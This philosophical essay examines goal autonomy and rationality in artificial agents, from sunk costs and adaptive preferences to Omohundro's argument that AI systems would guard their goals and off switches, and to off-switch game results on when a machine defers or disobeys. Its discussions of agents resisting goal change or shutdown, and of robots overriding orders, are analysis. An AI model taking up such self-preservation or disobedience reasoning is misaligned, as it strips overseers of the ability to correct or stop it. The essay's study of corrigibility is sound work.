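The organisation theorist James March distinguished two kinds of rationality. In anticipatory rationality, an agent starts with goals and works out which actions will achieve them. In ex-post rationality, it acts first and then finds goals and preferences that justify what it has done. Bonifacio and colleagues think an agent needs both kinds when the world is hard to predict, even though ex-post rationality sounds like making excuses.

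Suppose a depot gives a delivery robot the goal of serving the old town, across the river, and a budget for getting there. A flood closes the bridge. The robot spends part of the budget on rubber tracks and a survey of the muddy riverside paths to look for another crossing, but there isn't one. By the time the bridge reopens, the robot can get around the riverside very well, but its tracks and survey are useless on the old town's paved streets.

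On the usual theory of choice, the robot should compare the benefit of serving the old town with the future cost of doing so. If the benefit is 10 and the cost is 6, moving scores 4 and the robot should cross the bridge. Bonifacio and colleagues also subtract a loss for leaving the tracks and survey unused. If that loss is 5, moving scores 10 − 6 − 5 = −1 and staying scores 0, so the robot should stay.

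They give two reasons for counting the loss. The robot paid a fixed price for the tracks, so each further use lowers the average cost per use, which they call an economy of reuse. The robot also can't easily sell the tracks or turn them into something else. If it had kept the money, it could have spent the money in the old town and lost nothing by moving. They expect the effect to be larger in older and more experienced agents, which have probably already used up their more convertible resources.

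So far the robot has only decided to stay. But Bonifacio and colleagues think the robot would be inconsistent if it chose a state it didn't find desirable. It therefore works out what it should have preferred to be satisfied with where it is, and adopts those preferences. Its current state becomes its goal, which they regard as the first appearance of goal autonomy.

The robot need not stay by the river, because its new preferences also change how it ranks every other situation it knows about. It may see another robot taking groceries to houseboats, calculate that this work would suit its tracks and be worth 3 more than staying put, and adopt it as a goal. Something unexpected may happen on the way, which gives the robot more odd skills and starts the process again.

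### Whether the idle tracks are a real loss

The model's recommendation depends on what the 5 represents. If it is money that the robot could still earn with its tracks by the river, staying is worth 5 and moving is worth 4, so the robot should stay. But the money it would give up by moving is an opportunity cost, which the ordinary theory of choice already includes. The robot can therefore reach the right answer with the preferences it had before, without coming to like the riverside. It should move if somebody offers it 2 for the tracks, because moving would then be worth 4 + 2 = 6.

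If the 5 is money that the robot has already spent, it is gone whether the robot moves or stays, so moving is worth 4 and staying is worth nothing. A robot that stayed would commit the sunk-cost fallacy, like a diner who finishes a horrible meal because she has paid for it.

A lower average cost per journey doesn't give the robot a reason to make more journeys. Tracks that cost 30 average 3 a journey over ten journeys and 2 over fifteen, but the robot has spent 30 either way, and five extra journeys that nobody needs save nothing. Using the tracks would save money if the robot would otherwise have to hire a vehicle, but that saving is an ordinary future benefit.

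A further problem is that if the robot's only goal is the one the depot gave it, working by the river is worth nothing to the robot, however well its tracks suit the mud. The work becomes worth 5 only after the robot changes its preferences, so that value can't be its reason for changing them.

Bonifacio and colleagues quote the standard objection, Johnstone's statement that sunk costs are "strictly irrelevant" to decisions because no action can reduce them. They reply that people do take these costs into account, and they want to make sense of behaviour that traditional theories label irrational. They acknowledge that other researchers explain some of it as an attempt to save face after a failure. But the fact that people consider sunk costs doesn't show that it is rational to do so, and where persistence is rational, it seems to bring a future benefit. For example, a builder who finishes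 an unprofitable job may get more work because customers trust her.

The same applies to Bonifacio and colleagues' account of why social relations often last longer than we would expect from each party's immediate advantage. They suggest that people have invested in one another and can't transfer the investment to anyone else. Suppose Ana keeps working with Ben, who is rather slow, because it took them a year to learn to carry pianos together. If learning with somebody new would take another year, that gives her good reason to stay with Ben. The year she has already spent doesn't add to that reason.

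The argument from consistency is also weak. A traveller stranded at an airport may choose to sleep on a bench because the floor is worse. She can make that choice without wanting to be stranded, because she only needs to prefer the bench to the floor, as she did before she was stranded.

Their best defence is a quotation from the computer scientist Jon Doyle, who says that people in situations they had never considered try to decide which beliefs and preferences to adopt, and don't judge themselves irrational. A robot whose instructions don't cover floods may have no preference between waiting by the river and going home, and it needs one before it can act sensibly. This supports a modest version of claim C, on which an agent must be able to extend its preferences to new cases. But it gives the robot no reason to extend them in whatever direction favours its past spending, and the depot could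 supply the missing preference instead.

An agent in an unpredictable world can change its goals without changing its preferences. Harland, Morley and colleagues (2014) write in *An Operational Semantics for the Goal Life-Cycle in BDI Agents* that such an agent needs to check regularly whether its current goals are the most appropriate ones to pursue. A robot might drop a delivery because the customer has moved away, and still rank every outcome as it did before.

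Someone could give up the part about sunk costs and still hold that an agent's goals should reflect its own experience. In *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (2024), van Lier and Muñoz-Gil describe agents as systems whose goals always depend on what they have learned and achieved, their abilities, and their surroundings. Whether a cat pushes a glass off the table can be up to the cat, but its owner learns to expect this from a particular cat because of that cat's past. By this standard, the robot's liking for the riverside would be more its own than the address the depot typed in. But van Lier and Muñoz-Gil are explaining what makes something an agent, and an experience can influence a goal without being a good reason for it. They also treat an agent's autonomy as a kind of authenticity, which excludes distorting influences, and being stuck somewhere may be one.

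### Sour grapes

The political theorist Jon Elster examined this kind of influence in *Sour Grapes* (1983). He took the title from the fable of a fox that can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. The fox has what Elster calls an adaptive preference, one that has shifted to match what the agent can get.

Elster distinguishes a thin notion of rationality from a broad one. In the thin sense, an agent is rational if its beliefs and desires are consistent and its actions fit them. The broad sense also requires the agent's beliefs to be well grounded in the evidence and its desires to be autonomous. The fox can be rational in the thin sense, since it doesn't want the grapes and makes no effort to get them. It isn't rational in the broad sense, because it stopped wanting them only when it couldn't have them.

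Elster's view supports Bonifacio and colleagues' general position better than their own argument does. If he is right to include autonomy in rationality, an agent can have coherent desires, pursue them efficiently, and still fall short of full rationality because of how it came to have them. But Bonifacio and colleagues say goal autonomy first appears when the robot learns to want the riverside, and that desire seems to be an adaptive preference, which is Elster's standard example of a desire that isn't autonomous.

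The robot could still reach the old town at a cost of 6, whereas the fox can't reach the grapes. This difference is minor, because Bonifacio and colleagues also recommend changing one's mind when planned achievements become unrealistic, and the fox's plan is unrealistic.

Another of Elster's distinctions could play a larger part in the argument. He contrasts adaptive preferences, which form through a causal process that the person doesn't control or notice, with character planning, in which someone deliberately shapes her own desires. A Stoic who trains herself not to want wealth may end up with the same desires as someone who lost interest in money after failing to make any, but she chose them. The robot asks itself which preferences would make it satisfied, so its change of mind seems closer to the Stoic's.

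But the Stoic had a reason for the training before she began it, such as a wish for peace of mind. If the robot also has a standing goal of being satisfied, changing its other preferences is a means to that goal. The robot hasn't formed a new final goal, and an engineer may well have installed its deepest preference. If it has no such goal, it is hard to see why it would look for preferences that make it satisfied rather than cross the bridge.

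Elster also separates adaptation from learning by considering whether a preference would last if the lost option became available again. Someone who moves from a village to a city may come to prefer the city after living in both, and she won't change her mind just because a village cottage comes up for sale. Suppose the depot offers to carry the robot to the old town for free. If the robot then loses its enthusiasm for the riverside, it was only adjusting to its situation. If it has found that riverside customers need it more and still wants to stay, it has probably learned something.

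Adaptation isn't always a fault. A runner who loses a leg and gradually comes to care more about chess has fitted her preferences to what she can do, and few people would call her irrational. Elster could say that she has discovered what is good about chess, unlike the fox, who has learned nothing about grapes. This is plausible, but it means that whether the change is rational depends on the merits of the new goal as well as its history. Elster also admits that he has no satisfactory definition of autonomous desires. A defender of the instrumental view can refuse to use "rational" in the broad sense, and say that nothing is wrong with the fox's reasoning even if its preference has an unfortunate history.

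### Why an agent might protect its final goal

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro gave an influential argument for keeping final goals in *The basic AI drives* (2008), where he claimed that almost all advanced AI systems would protect their utility functions from modification. The argument applies to any agent that can foresee the effects of changing its goals. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) illustrates it with chess. An agent whose goal is to play good chess should resist changing that goal if the change would mean playing less chess.

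Suppose the delivery robot's final goal is for as many parcels as possible to arrive. It has a hundred working days left and delivers ten parcels a day. A window cleaner offers it a software update that would make it want to wash windows instead, and it could wash fifty a day.

| | Parcels delivered | Windows washed |
|---|---|---|
| **Refuse the update** | 1,000 | 0 |
| **Accept the update** | 0 | 5,000 |

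The robot has to decide before the update, when it still cares about parcels and not about windows. By that standard, it should refuse, even though it would consider its life a great success after the update.

In *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) gives the example of an agent that loves books and acquires the goal of burning them, perhaps at the suggestion of a malicious arsonist. The agent would then work against everything it used to want. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky says he wouldn't knowingly take a pill that made him enjoy murder, because he now prefers that people not die. Bostrom argues that agents with very different aims would all have reason to keep their final goals. He limits the argument to final goals because agents routinely need to change the goals they hold only as means to other goals.

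This conflicts with claim C. When the robot by the river considers becoming content with its surroundings, it still wants to serve the old town. By that standard, moving is worth 4 and staying is worth nothing, and becoming content would only make it less likely to move. So it should reject the new preferences for the same reason that it rejects the window cleaner's update. It makes no difference that the depot gave the robot its goal, since the argument applies equally to goals that agents chose for themselves.

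Omohundro describes three exceptional cases in which a rational agent might change its own goals. In the first, the agent's goal refers to its own goals. For example, an agent that wants to spend as long as possible with a utility function of zero would best achieve this by rewriting itself. In the second, storing a large utility function takes a lot of resources, so the agent might delete parts it doesn't expect to need. The third, which he credits to Carl Shulman, is that an agent can deter others by coming to value revenge for its own sake and letting them see this.

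For example, suppose the robot would deliver a hundred parcels this week if thieves left it alone. Thieves steal twenty because they know that chasing them would make the robot miss thirty more deliveries, so it won't try. If it changed itself to want to catch thieves no matter how many deliveries it missed, most of them would stay away. Let p be the chance that one steals from it anyway, in which case it makes fifty fewer deliveries, twenty because of the theft and thirty because of the chase. Its expected total is then 100 − 50p. If p is below 0.4, this is more than the eighty it would deliver without the change, so by its present goal the robot should make the change.

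Bostrom allows similar exceptions and adds that an agent may have a final goal about what sort of agent to be, such as a compassionate one. He also mentions people who aren't especially fond of children but decide to have a child, expecting to love it for its own sake. They may already value becoming parents, in which case their present goals favour the change.

In all these exceptions, as in the main argument, the agent changes its goals only if the change scores well by its current goals. It can even rewrite its own utility function without judging that its old goal was mistaken.

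### Whether abandoning a goal is irrational

An agent could have reason to keep its goal and still not be irrational if it gave the goal up. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) claim that abandoning a goal is never instrumentally irrational. They accept that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it. But they argue that once the agent has given the goal up, it no longer needs to take the means to it. So there is no time at which the agent has a goal and fails to take the means to it.

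In a LessWrong discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a critic simplifies one of the paper's examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. If she doesn't press a certain button on the first day, she will lose this goal and never finish. She knows this, spends the day painting, and doesn't press the button. On the second day, she stops painting because she no longer wants the wall to be blue. The critic says Marian was irrational when she decided not to press the button, because she still had the goal and pressing the button was necessary to achieve it.

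Southan and colleagues reply that instrumental rationality doesn't prohibit an agent from setting itself up to fail at a goal it will no longer have when it fails. This is hard to accept as a general rule. If Marian needed to order more paint on Monday and didn't bother, she would be irrational on Monday, even though the paint wouldn't run out until Tuesday. The button seems to be a means, just as the paint is.

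One difference, though, is that nobody will be disappointed on Tuesday if Marian has lost her goal. Whether this matters depends on what she wants, since she might want the wall to be blue even if she later stops caring about it, or only as long as she goes on wanting it. Most appetites are of the second kind. In another of the paper's examples, Ronya gives up on Monday night her goal of eating cake whenever somebody offers it to her, and on Tuesday she declines a slice. If she wanted cake only because she liked it, she hasn't frustrated any of her desires. A parent who wants her children to be safe is different, because she wouldn't be reassured to hear that she will soon stop minding whether they are.

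Another participant in the LessWrong discussion expresses the difference mathematically. Let V₀ be how the agent values things at the start, Vₜ how it values them at time t, and sₜ the state of the world at that time. An agent can try to maximise either of two totals:

Total A = V₀(s₁) + V₀(s₂) + V₀(s₃) + …

Total B = V₁(s₁) + V₂(s₂) + V₃(s₃) + …

An agent that judges the whole future by its original values will normally protect them. An agent that maximises its satisfaction at each moment, judged by the values it will have then, would do best to give itself a very easy goal as soon as possible, such as rivers flowing downhill. One of the paper's authors replies that they don't assume the agent tries to maximise its satisfaction in this way. They claim only that an agent that gives up its goal hasn't made an instrumental mistake.

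Omohundro's argument is therefore sound for agents that care about what happens after their goals change, which probably includes most agents with long-term projects. The same author finds it plausible that developers will build AI systems like this. But the argument then depends on what an agent cares about, so it doesn't show that instrumental rationality alone requires every agent to keep its final goals.

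Neither side of this dispute helps Bonifacio and colleagues much. Claim C says that the agent has to change its goal, but if Southan and colleagues are right, the robot may either abandon the old town or keep its goal without being irrational.

### Whether a better understanding could change a final goal

The philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig thinks some artificial agents would revise their goals because they understood more. In *Fully Autonomous AI* (2020), he calls the case for goal preservation the finality argument. In one version, a change of final goal would have to serve some higher goal, but by definition no goal is higher than the final one.

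Totschnig considers two familiar objections to the finality argument and thinks that neither is conclusive. The first is that people do change their ultimate goals, as when someone who has devoted herself to politics decides to live for her family. Defenders of the argument reply that evolution and society have left people with a jumble of competing motives, so nobody's goal was really final. The second objection is that it is unintelligent for a machine to pursue the same goal whatever it learns, especially if the goal is to turn the universe into paperclips. Defenders reply that this only seems unintelligent by human standards, which a machine need not share. Totschnig thinks both replies have some force.

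His own objection is that an agent's goals depend in two ways on its understanding of the world. The agent has to understand what its goal means, and in his view it also has to consider the goal valid.

To show how meaning can change, Totschnig uses an argument from the philosopher Steve Petersen about an extremely powerful AI system whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. If the system used up all the paper and all the people, nobody could clip anything with the objects it had made, so it might conclude that they weren't paperclips. It would then have reason to stop much earlier. An engineer could try to prevent this by specifying the objects' alloy, shape and size without mentioning paper. But technical terms depend on scientific theories, which may turn out to be wrong. Someone who received an old instruction to extract phlogiston, a substance chemists once believed in, would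 have to decide whether to ignore the instruction or work out what its author would have wanted if he had known modern chemistry.

Bostrom accepts that an AI system might discover that its concepts were confused and have to rethink its goal. Defenders of the finality argument can say that such a system keeps its goal and gets better at understanding it. For example, a robot ordered to deliver to the town hall may learn that the council has moved and go to the new building. It has reinterpreted the depot's orders, but it is still trying to carry them out.

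Totschnig replies that nobody can predict how a very intelligent system would reinterpret its goal, so for practical purposes it decides for itself what its goal will be. The claim about unpredictability seems right, and engineers have reason to worry about it. But it doesn't follow that the system decides its own goal, because an interpretation can surprise everyone without the agent having chosen it by its own standards. Totschnig's case is stronger when the old instruction doesn't settle what to do. Anyone who has to carry out an order about phlogiston, which doesn't exist, must decide part of what the order means, and that is at least a little like setting a goal.

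Totschnig considers his argument about validity the decisive one. He argues that a general intelligence, meaning one that understands the world broadly and not just a single domain, would understand goals well enough to know that a goal has authority only if it serves some value or principle. It would therefore adopt a goal only if it found the goal valid by values it recognised. Where values come from is an unsolved problem, but Totschnig argued in an earlier paper that we should expect the system to change its original goal under any of the main theories, which trace values to the objective world, reason, evolution or the agent's own will. He concludes that people needn't fear a paperclip-maker but also can't hope for a powerful machine that stays under their control.

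The argument moves too quickly from knowing that a goal needs a justification to caring whether it has one. As in Dung's reply about moral knowledge, a paperclip-maker could know that its goal had no justification and go on making paperclips. Totschnig could answer that a system that treated the lack of justification as irrelevant wouldn't understand what a justification was. But he would then need to show that a machine can't plan, predict and learn extremely well without that understanding. Defenders of the orthogonality thesis think it can, and calling the system a general intelligence doesn't settle whether they are right.

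Final goals also raise a problem for Totschnig's claim that goals get their authority from higher values. The claim fits Ana's goal of delivering a parcel, which she has in order to pay her rent. But a final goal serves no higher value, and the agent may treat it as the value that justifies everything else. If even the highest value needed another to support it, no agent could finish justifying its goals.

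His conclusion is hardest to accept on the theory that values come from the agent's own will. If the system wants only to make paperclips, discovering that values depend on what it wants gives it no reason to stop. It might decide that the goal expressed its makers' will and that it ought to find a goal of its own, but only if it already cared whose will the goal expressed.

### Where criticism of a goal can start

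On Omohundro's side of the debate, an agent can criticise a goal only by using the goals it already has. It can still drop a cherished plan if it finds that the plan serves its final goal badly, but it can judge the final goal only by that goal itself. Totschnig assumes that understanding can give an agent a further standard, because a good enough grasp of what makes goals valid would itself lead the agent to reject an invalid one. For Elster, criticism can start from how an agent came to have a desire. Bonifacio and colleagues start from what the agent has become able to do, which seems the least promising place, since someone can be very good at something not worth doing.

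An agent may be able to correct its values without accepting either Omohundro's picture or Totschnig's as a whole. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* begins from the common thoughts that people can learn more about what is right and change their minds for the better, and that murder wouldn't become right if someone took a pill that made her think so. Suppose an agent's final goal is to divide things fairly, and it believes that equal slices of pie are always fair. It then learns that a guest hasn't eaten for two days, and gives her more. The agent has changed its view of what is fair but kept its goal of dividing things fairly, so it has no reason to resist this change as it would resist such a pill.

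An agent with this sort of goal can revise a great deal, but only if it already cares about getting something right. A paperclip-maker with a precise list of alloys and sizes doesn't care about this. Agents with several aims and no settled way of weighing them fall between these two. For example, a robot that cares about speed and about not frightening pedestrians may find that its instructions don't specify how to trade one against the other. It then can't simply calculate what to do. It has to settle the tradeoff itself or ask, because its existing goals allow more than one answer.

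People are usually in this position. On Watson's theory of values, a woman can leave politics for her family without judging the choice from outside everything she cares about. This also makes the dispute between Totschnig and Omohundro hard to settle by observation. If a capable machine read some philosophy and then gave up the goal its designers intended, Totschnig could say that understanding had led it to change its goal. Omohundro's defenders could say that training had already given it other goals, and that the reading had only shown it how badly the intended goal served them.

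## Artificial agents built to pursue other people's goals

A machine with a fixed final goal has reason to protect that goal, as Omohundro argued. It also has reason to stay switched on because, as Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee has reason to disable its off switch even if it doesn't fear death.

Russell's remedy is to give the machine a different kind of goal. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) restates his proposal as three principles: the machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it starts out uncertain what they are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

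Researchers call models of this kind assistance games. In the standard version, a person and a machine share one utility function, but only the person knows what it is. The machine resembles the servile courier, whose only standing goal was for the depot to get whatever it wanted. But the machine has to work out what the person wants, and it treats orders as evidence of this.

### Why a machine might let itself be stopped

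*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) shows that a machine built to pursue other people's goals can have good reason to leave its off switch alone. Suppose a delivery robot finds nobody home and considers leaving the parcel with a neighbour. It can do so without asking, take the parcel back to the depot, or message the customer and wait for her to approve the plan or stop it.

Let U be the value to the customer of leaving the parcel next door. She knows U and the robot doesn't. The robot thinks there is a 0.6 chance that she would be pleased, which is worth +10, and a 0.4 chance that she and the neighbour have fallen out, which is worth −20. Taking the parcel back is worth 0. If she answers correctly, the three options have these expected values:

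- Leave the parcel: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2
- Take it back: 0
- Ask: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Asking is worth 6 because she will approve the plan if it is good and stop it if it is bad. In general, asking is worth E[max(U, 0)], the average of the larger of U and 0 in each case. Without asking, the robot can get at most max(E[U], 0). Asking is never worth less than this, because max(U, 0) is at least as large as both U and 0 in every case, so its average is at least as large as both E[U] and 0.

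Asking has the advantage unless the robot is certain. Even if the robot assigns a 0.99 probability to the customer being pleased, asking is worth 9.9 and leaving the parcel is worth 9.7.

It matters that the customer's decision depends on U. If a coin toss decided whether the robot could go ahead, waiting would be worth only half of 9.7, and the robot would do better to act. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues similarly contrast a robot switched off by a person with one switched off by lightning. The robot can learn something about what the person wants from her decision. In many standard models, an agent can't learn anything more about its goal, so it can replace all the goals it might have with their average and behave the same way. This no longer holds when someone who knows the goal can switch the agent off, because the agent can then learn about the goal from that person's decision.

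A robot that lets the customer stop it doesn't sacrifice anything. If she prevents it from starting a quarrel, that serves its own aim. The charge that a servile agent acts against its own interest therefore doesn't apply to it, unless its makers also give it some other interest.

### When the person makes mistakes

Now suppose the customer gives the wrong answer with probability e, whether the plan is good or bad. Asking is then worth:

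0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 20 × e = 6 − 14e

This falls to 0, the value of taking the parcel back, when e is 6/14, or about 0.43. The robot should therefore ask unless the customer's answers are barely better than a coin toss. A more confident robot should ask only if her answers are much more reliable than that.

| Chance that she would be pleased | Leave the parcel | Take it back | Ask | Asking is best if |
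|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | −2 | 0 | 6 − 14e | e is below about 0.43 |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 0 | 9.9 − 10.1e | e is below about 0.02 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car taking an unattended toddler to preschool. The car knows very well what it should do and the toddler doesn't, so it would be irresponsible for the car to show him a big red off switch.

Their own model of mistakes is more favourable to people, because it makes errors less likely when more is at stake. The chance that a person lets the plan go ahead is 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means a more erratic person. If β is 10, the customer wrongly stops the good plan 27 per cent of the time but approves the bad one only 12 per cent. Asking her is still worth about 3.4.

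*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any beliefs the robot has and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. Benavoli and colleagues object that this analysis treats an irrational person as someone who minimises her own utility. The constant error rate e has the same fault because it implies that the customer sometimes picks the worse option, however much is at stake. In their model, people are rational within the limits of their cognitive abilities. They prove that a machine will remain under such a person's supervision only if it explicitly represents its uncertainty about her preferences. Systems that produce a single best guess, such as standard neural networks, don't meet this condition.

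People can also seem more error-prone than they are. Someone choosing between two options she can't compare may pick one on Monday and the other on Thursday. Benavoli and colleagues show that she will look irrational to the machine, even though she has made no mistake about what she wants. This could be dangerous, because the machine has a reason to stop asking her if she seems to make many errors.

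*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies orders instead of vetoes. In its model, a robot receives a series of orders from a person who sometimes chooses badly, and it uses the orders to estimate her preferences. The robot's obedience is the probability that it follows an order. Its "autonomy advantage" is the extra reward it expects to achieve for her compared with doing what she said.

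Milli and colleagues proved that a robot that acts on the average of its beliefs about a person's preferences does at least as well as one that blindly obeys her. The two robots behave identically only if she is perfectly rational. The more irrational she is, the more the robot can gain in the long run by sometimes disobeying her, though it takes longer to learn because her orders are worse evidence of what she wants.

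The proof assumes that the robot knows what might matter to her. Milli and colleagues dropped this assumption in simulations of choices among ten actions. When the robot's model left out features that the person cared about, it disobeyed too often and could do worse than a blindly obedient robot. For example, if a customer sends a robot the long way round to avoid waking her baby, a robot whose model leaves out noise might conclude that she made a mistake and drive past the baby. Adding irrelevant features to the model was much safer. The robot became more obedient than it needed to be, but it still did better than a blindly obedient one.

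Milli and colleagues also proposed a way for the robot to detect that its model is missing something. The robot obeys the first ten orders and checks, for each one, whether it would have chosen to follow that order after learning from that order alone. A robot with a good model nearly always would, so if this one often wouldn't, it should keep obeying rather than trust its model. They concluded that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but should err on the side of obedience until then. Their simulated people had randomly generated preferences, so we can't infer from the results how often a real machine would misjudge a real person.

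### When each side knows something the other doesn't

Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) showed in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* that it may be best for a helpful machine to act without asking, even if the person is perfectly rational.

In their example, a woman wants an assistant to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant has code that works on only one version, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has the values below, and not running it is worth 0.

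| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| **Computer runs 1.0** | +3 | −5 |
| **Computer runs 2.0** | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, she should say no to version 1.0, because the risk of a crash outweighs the benefit, and yes to version 2.0. The average is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. Suppose instead that the assistant runs the older code without asking, since that can't do much harm, and asks only about the newer code. The average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. The woman is better off if the assistant doesn't always consult her, even though she always answers reasonably.

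The difficulty is that neither of them has all the relevant information. If the assistant could tell her which kind of code it had, she could make every decision herself and the average would rise to 2. Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant can always defer to a rational person who knows everything it knows. But when the person knows less than that, giving her more information, or the assistant less, sometimes makes the assistant defer less. Letting them exchange a limited amount of information can have the same effect.

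Garber and colleagues also mention a proof by Freedman and Gleave that the original result depends on answering being no burden to people. In the parcel example, the robot that is 99 per cent sure gains only 0.2 by asking. If the burden of answering the message is greater than 0.2 for the customer, the robot should leave the parcel without asking her.

A machine can be entirely devoted to satisfying someone's preferences without always obeying her, because it treats obedience as a means and defers when doing so serves her.

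### Whether the assistant has goals of its own

Under Conte and colleagues' 1998 definition, the assistant is goal-autonomous because it adopts every new goal as a means to the aim it already has. Luck and d'Inverno require only one non-derivative motivation, so they would agree as long as that aim serves no further purpose of the assistant's. The assistant also passes an even easier test from a forum post, *Autonomy, utility, and desire; against consequentialism in AI design*, which counts an agent as autonomous if it has sensors and actuators, an internal representation of its goals, and a way of planning actions that serve them.

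The assistant fails Bonifacio and colleagues' test, which requires an agent to produce the interest behind its goals itself. It may choose which parcel to deliver first, but the customer's preferences determine what counts as a good choice. In the earlier example, the depot gave its robot a scoring formula, whereas the assistant has to discover its formula. That may take a lot of intelligence, but the assistant still doesn't choose the formula.

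The assistant isn't autonomous in Kant's sense either, because its principle depends on what somebody happens to want. On the endorsement view, it would need some attitude towards its own aim to be autonomous, and Russell's three principles don't give it one.

The assistant is easier to call rational than the simple delivery robot, which might be arational. The assistant revises its beliefs in light of evidence and can make identifiable mistakes, such as leaving the parcel when asking is worth 6. It has no say over the criteria that fix its goals, and Kantians may still deny that it is rational, but anyone who accepts the instrumental standard has good reason to call it rational. Those who do should reject claim C, because at no stage would the assistant serve its aim better by replacing the customer's preferences with its own.

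The assistant will readily change its mind about what the customer wants, but it has the usual reason to keep its aim of satisfying *her* preferences. If a thief offered to reprogram it to serve him, it should refuse. The off-switch game avoids this problem because the person who holds the switch is also the person whose preferences count. If the depot held the switch, the robot would have reason to leave it alone only to the extent that the depot's decisions were a good guide to what the customer wanted.

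### Authority instead of origin

*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) defines autonomy by who has authority over an agent. An agent is autonomous if nobody holds a "mandate" over it, and delegated if somebody does. A mandate is a record by which a principal authorises an agent to act on the principal's behalf, and the principal can revoke it. Ferreira writes that "ownership and goal origin do not decide the form", meaning whether an agent is autonomous or delegated. The paper is theoretical and reports no empirical results. Its author, João Dias Ferreira, works at the company Wyrde AI.

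An agent must have standing intentions and be able to perceive its situation, judge what matters in it, choose within constraints, and learn from feedback. A thermostat doesn't meet these requirements, so Ferreira calls it a delegated system rather than a delegated agent. A so-called autonomous car is delegated if its owner sets the destination and can override the trip. A coding agent working for a developer is also delegated, but a program that plays games against itself is autonomous.

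In the sense the theory develops, a goal comes from outside if someone else has the power to change it. This test can give very different results from one based on where the goal originated, as the table shows for a courier robot clever enough to count as an agent.

| The robot's situation | Bonifacio and colleagues | Ferreira |
|---|---|---|
| The depot gave it its goals and can revoke them | Not goal-autonomous | Delegated |
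| The depot gave it its goals, then closed for good | Not goal-autonomous | Autonomous |
| It forms its own preferences, but acts for the depot under a revocable mandate | Goal-autonomous | Delegated |

Ferreira's test has practical advantages. It is usually easier to find out who can cancel a robot's instructions than to decide whether its interests are its own product, and knowing who can cancel them helps determine who should answer for what the robot does. But this kind of autonomy has little to do with rationality. When the depot closes, the robot becomes autonomous overnight without any change in its beliefs, goals or reasoning, so it would be odd to say that the closure made it more rational.

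The definition is also awkward for agents with lives outside work. Ana delivers parcels under the depot's authority, but she chose the job and has plenty of goals that nobody at the depot knows about. Ferreira's classification would make her a delegated agent because a mandate exists, and we would have to add that the mandate covers only her working hours. Castelfranchi's view that an agent is autonomous from someone, with respect to something, describes her better.

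Ferreira separates a principal's authority over what an agent may do from an owner's power to shut it down, so an agent can be autonomous even though its owner may switch it off at any time. This distinction between permission and operation makes sense, but in practice an owner could use the switch as a threat. A robot that needs to stay on to achieve its goals would then have reason to do as the owner says, much as a courier does when the dispatcher threatens to sack her.

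Delegated agents can still show initiative. In one of Ferreira's examples, a personal assistant overhears its principal agree to a colleague's request for a report by Friday. Nobody has told the assistant to do anything, but it sees that Friday is full, sets aside time earlier in the week and drafts an outline. It doesn't send the report, because it doesn't have permission to. The assistant decides what to do and when, but it does so to protect the principal's commitments.

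Ferreira's account of "agency loss" helps to distinguish bad service from irrationality. Agency loss is the difference in value, by the mandate's standard, between the best action the mandate allows and the action the agent chose. Suppose a depot tells a robot to look after its customers, and the robot interprets this as an instruction to arrive early. It wakes a night nurse at seven in the morning. If this visit is worth 3 by the mandate's standard and a visit at noon, the best option allowed, is worth 8, the agency loss is 5. The robot may have reasoned correctly from the goal as it understood it, but it made a mistake in translating the depot's instruction into that goal.

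Ferreira lets a delegated agent learn from such errors and revise its view of what matters to the principal, but ordinary experience must not change its authority or its hard constraints. Bonifacio and colleagues want an agent to form new preferences when events surprise it. Ferreira would let a delegated agent do this only so far as the new preferences stayed within what the principal had authorised.

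### Claims that machines now revise their own goals

Some researchers think artificial agents already do more than pursue the goals people give them. In *From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning* (*Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence*, January 2026), Haidemariam contrasts older AI systems, which optimise objectives that someone else specifies, with "agentic" ones. According to the article, agentic systems can represent, evaluate and revise their own goals, moving from externally imposed objectives to "self-maintained purpose".

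There is little evidence for this claim, which would give many current systems something close to goal autonomy if it were true of goals in general. The journal classes the article as "Hypothesis and Theory". As a foundation for later empirical work, Haidemariam offers an equation for how a system maintains its goals and proposes measures such as "adaptive recovery". To support the claim that agentic systems reason about their own goals and standards, the article cites a 2023 paper by Shinn and colleagues on a system called Reflexion. Ferreira describes Reflexion as a loop of self-criticism that helps a system do better on later attempts. A system that fails to fix a program, criticises its approach and tries another has changed its plan, but it is still trying to fix the program because somebody asked it to.

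Ferreira also takes a more modest view of current systems. He says most of them start work in response to a prompt, a schedule or some other outside event, and can then carry out long, complicated tasks. They have considerable executive autonomy, but this doesn't amount to control over which ends they serve.

Willem Fourie's *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals* (2025) goes further and treats AI systems as artefacts whose ends always come from outside. Fourie borrows a distinction from Aristotle, who thought natural things have a source of change within themselves and artefacts, as such, do not. An oak tree grows and reproduces by its own nature. A wooden bed can burn because it is wood, but its purpose as a bed comes from the people who make and use it. Fourie thinks the ends of an AI system likewise come from design, training and deployment, even if the system can modify itself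 to some extent.

This gives defenders of an origin test the distinction they needed between evolved and designed goals, but it gives no reason to think that an artefact reasons worse than an animal with the same beliefs and goals.

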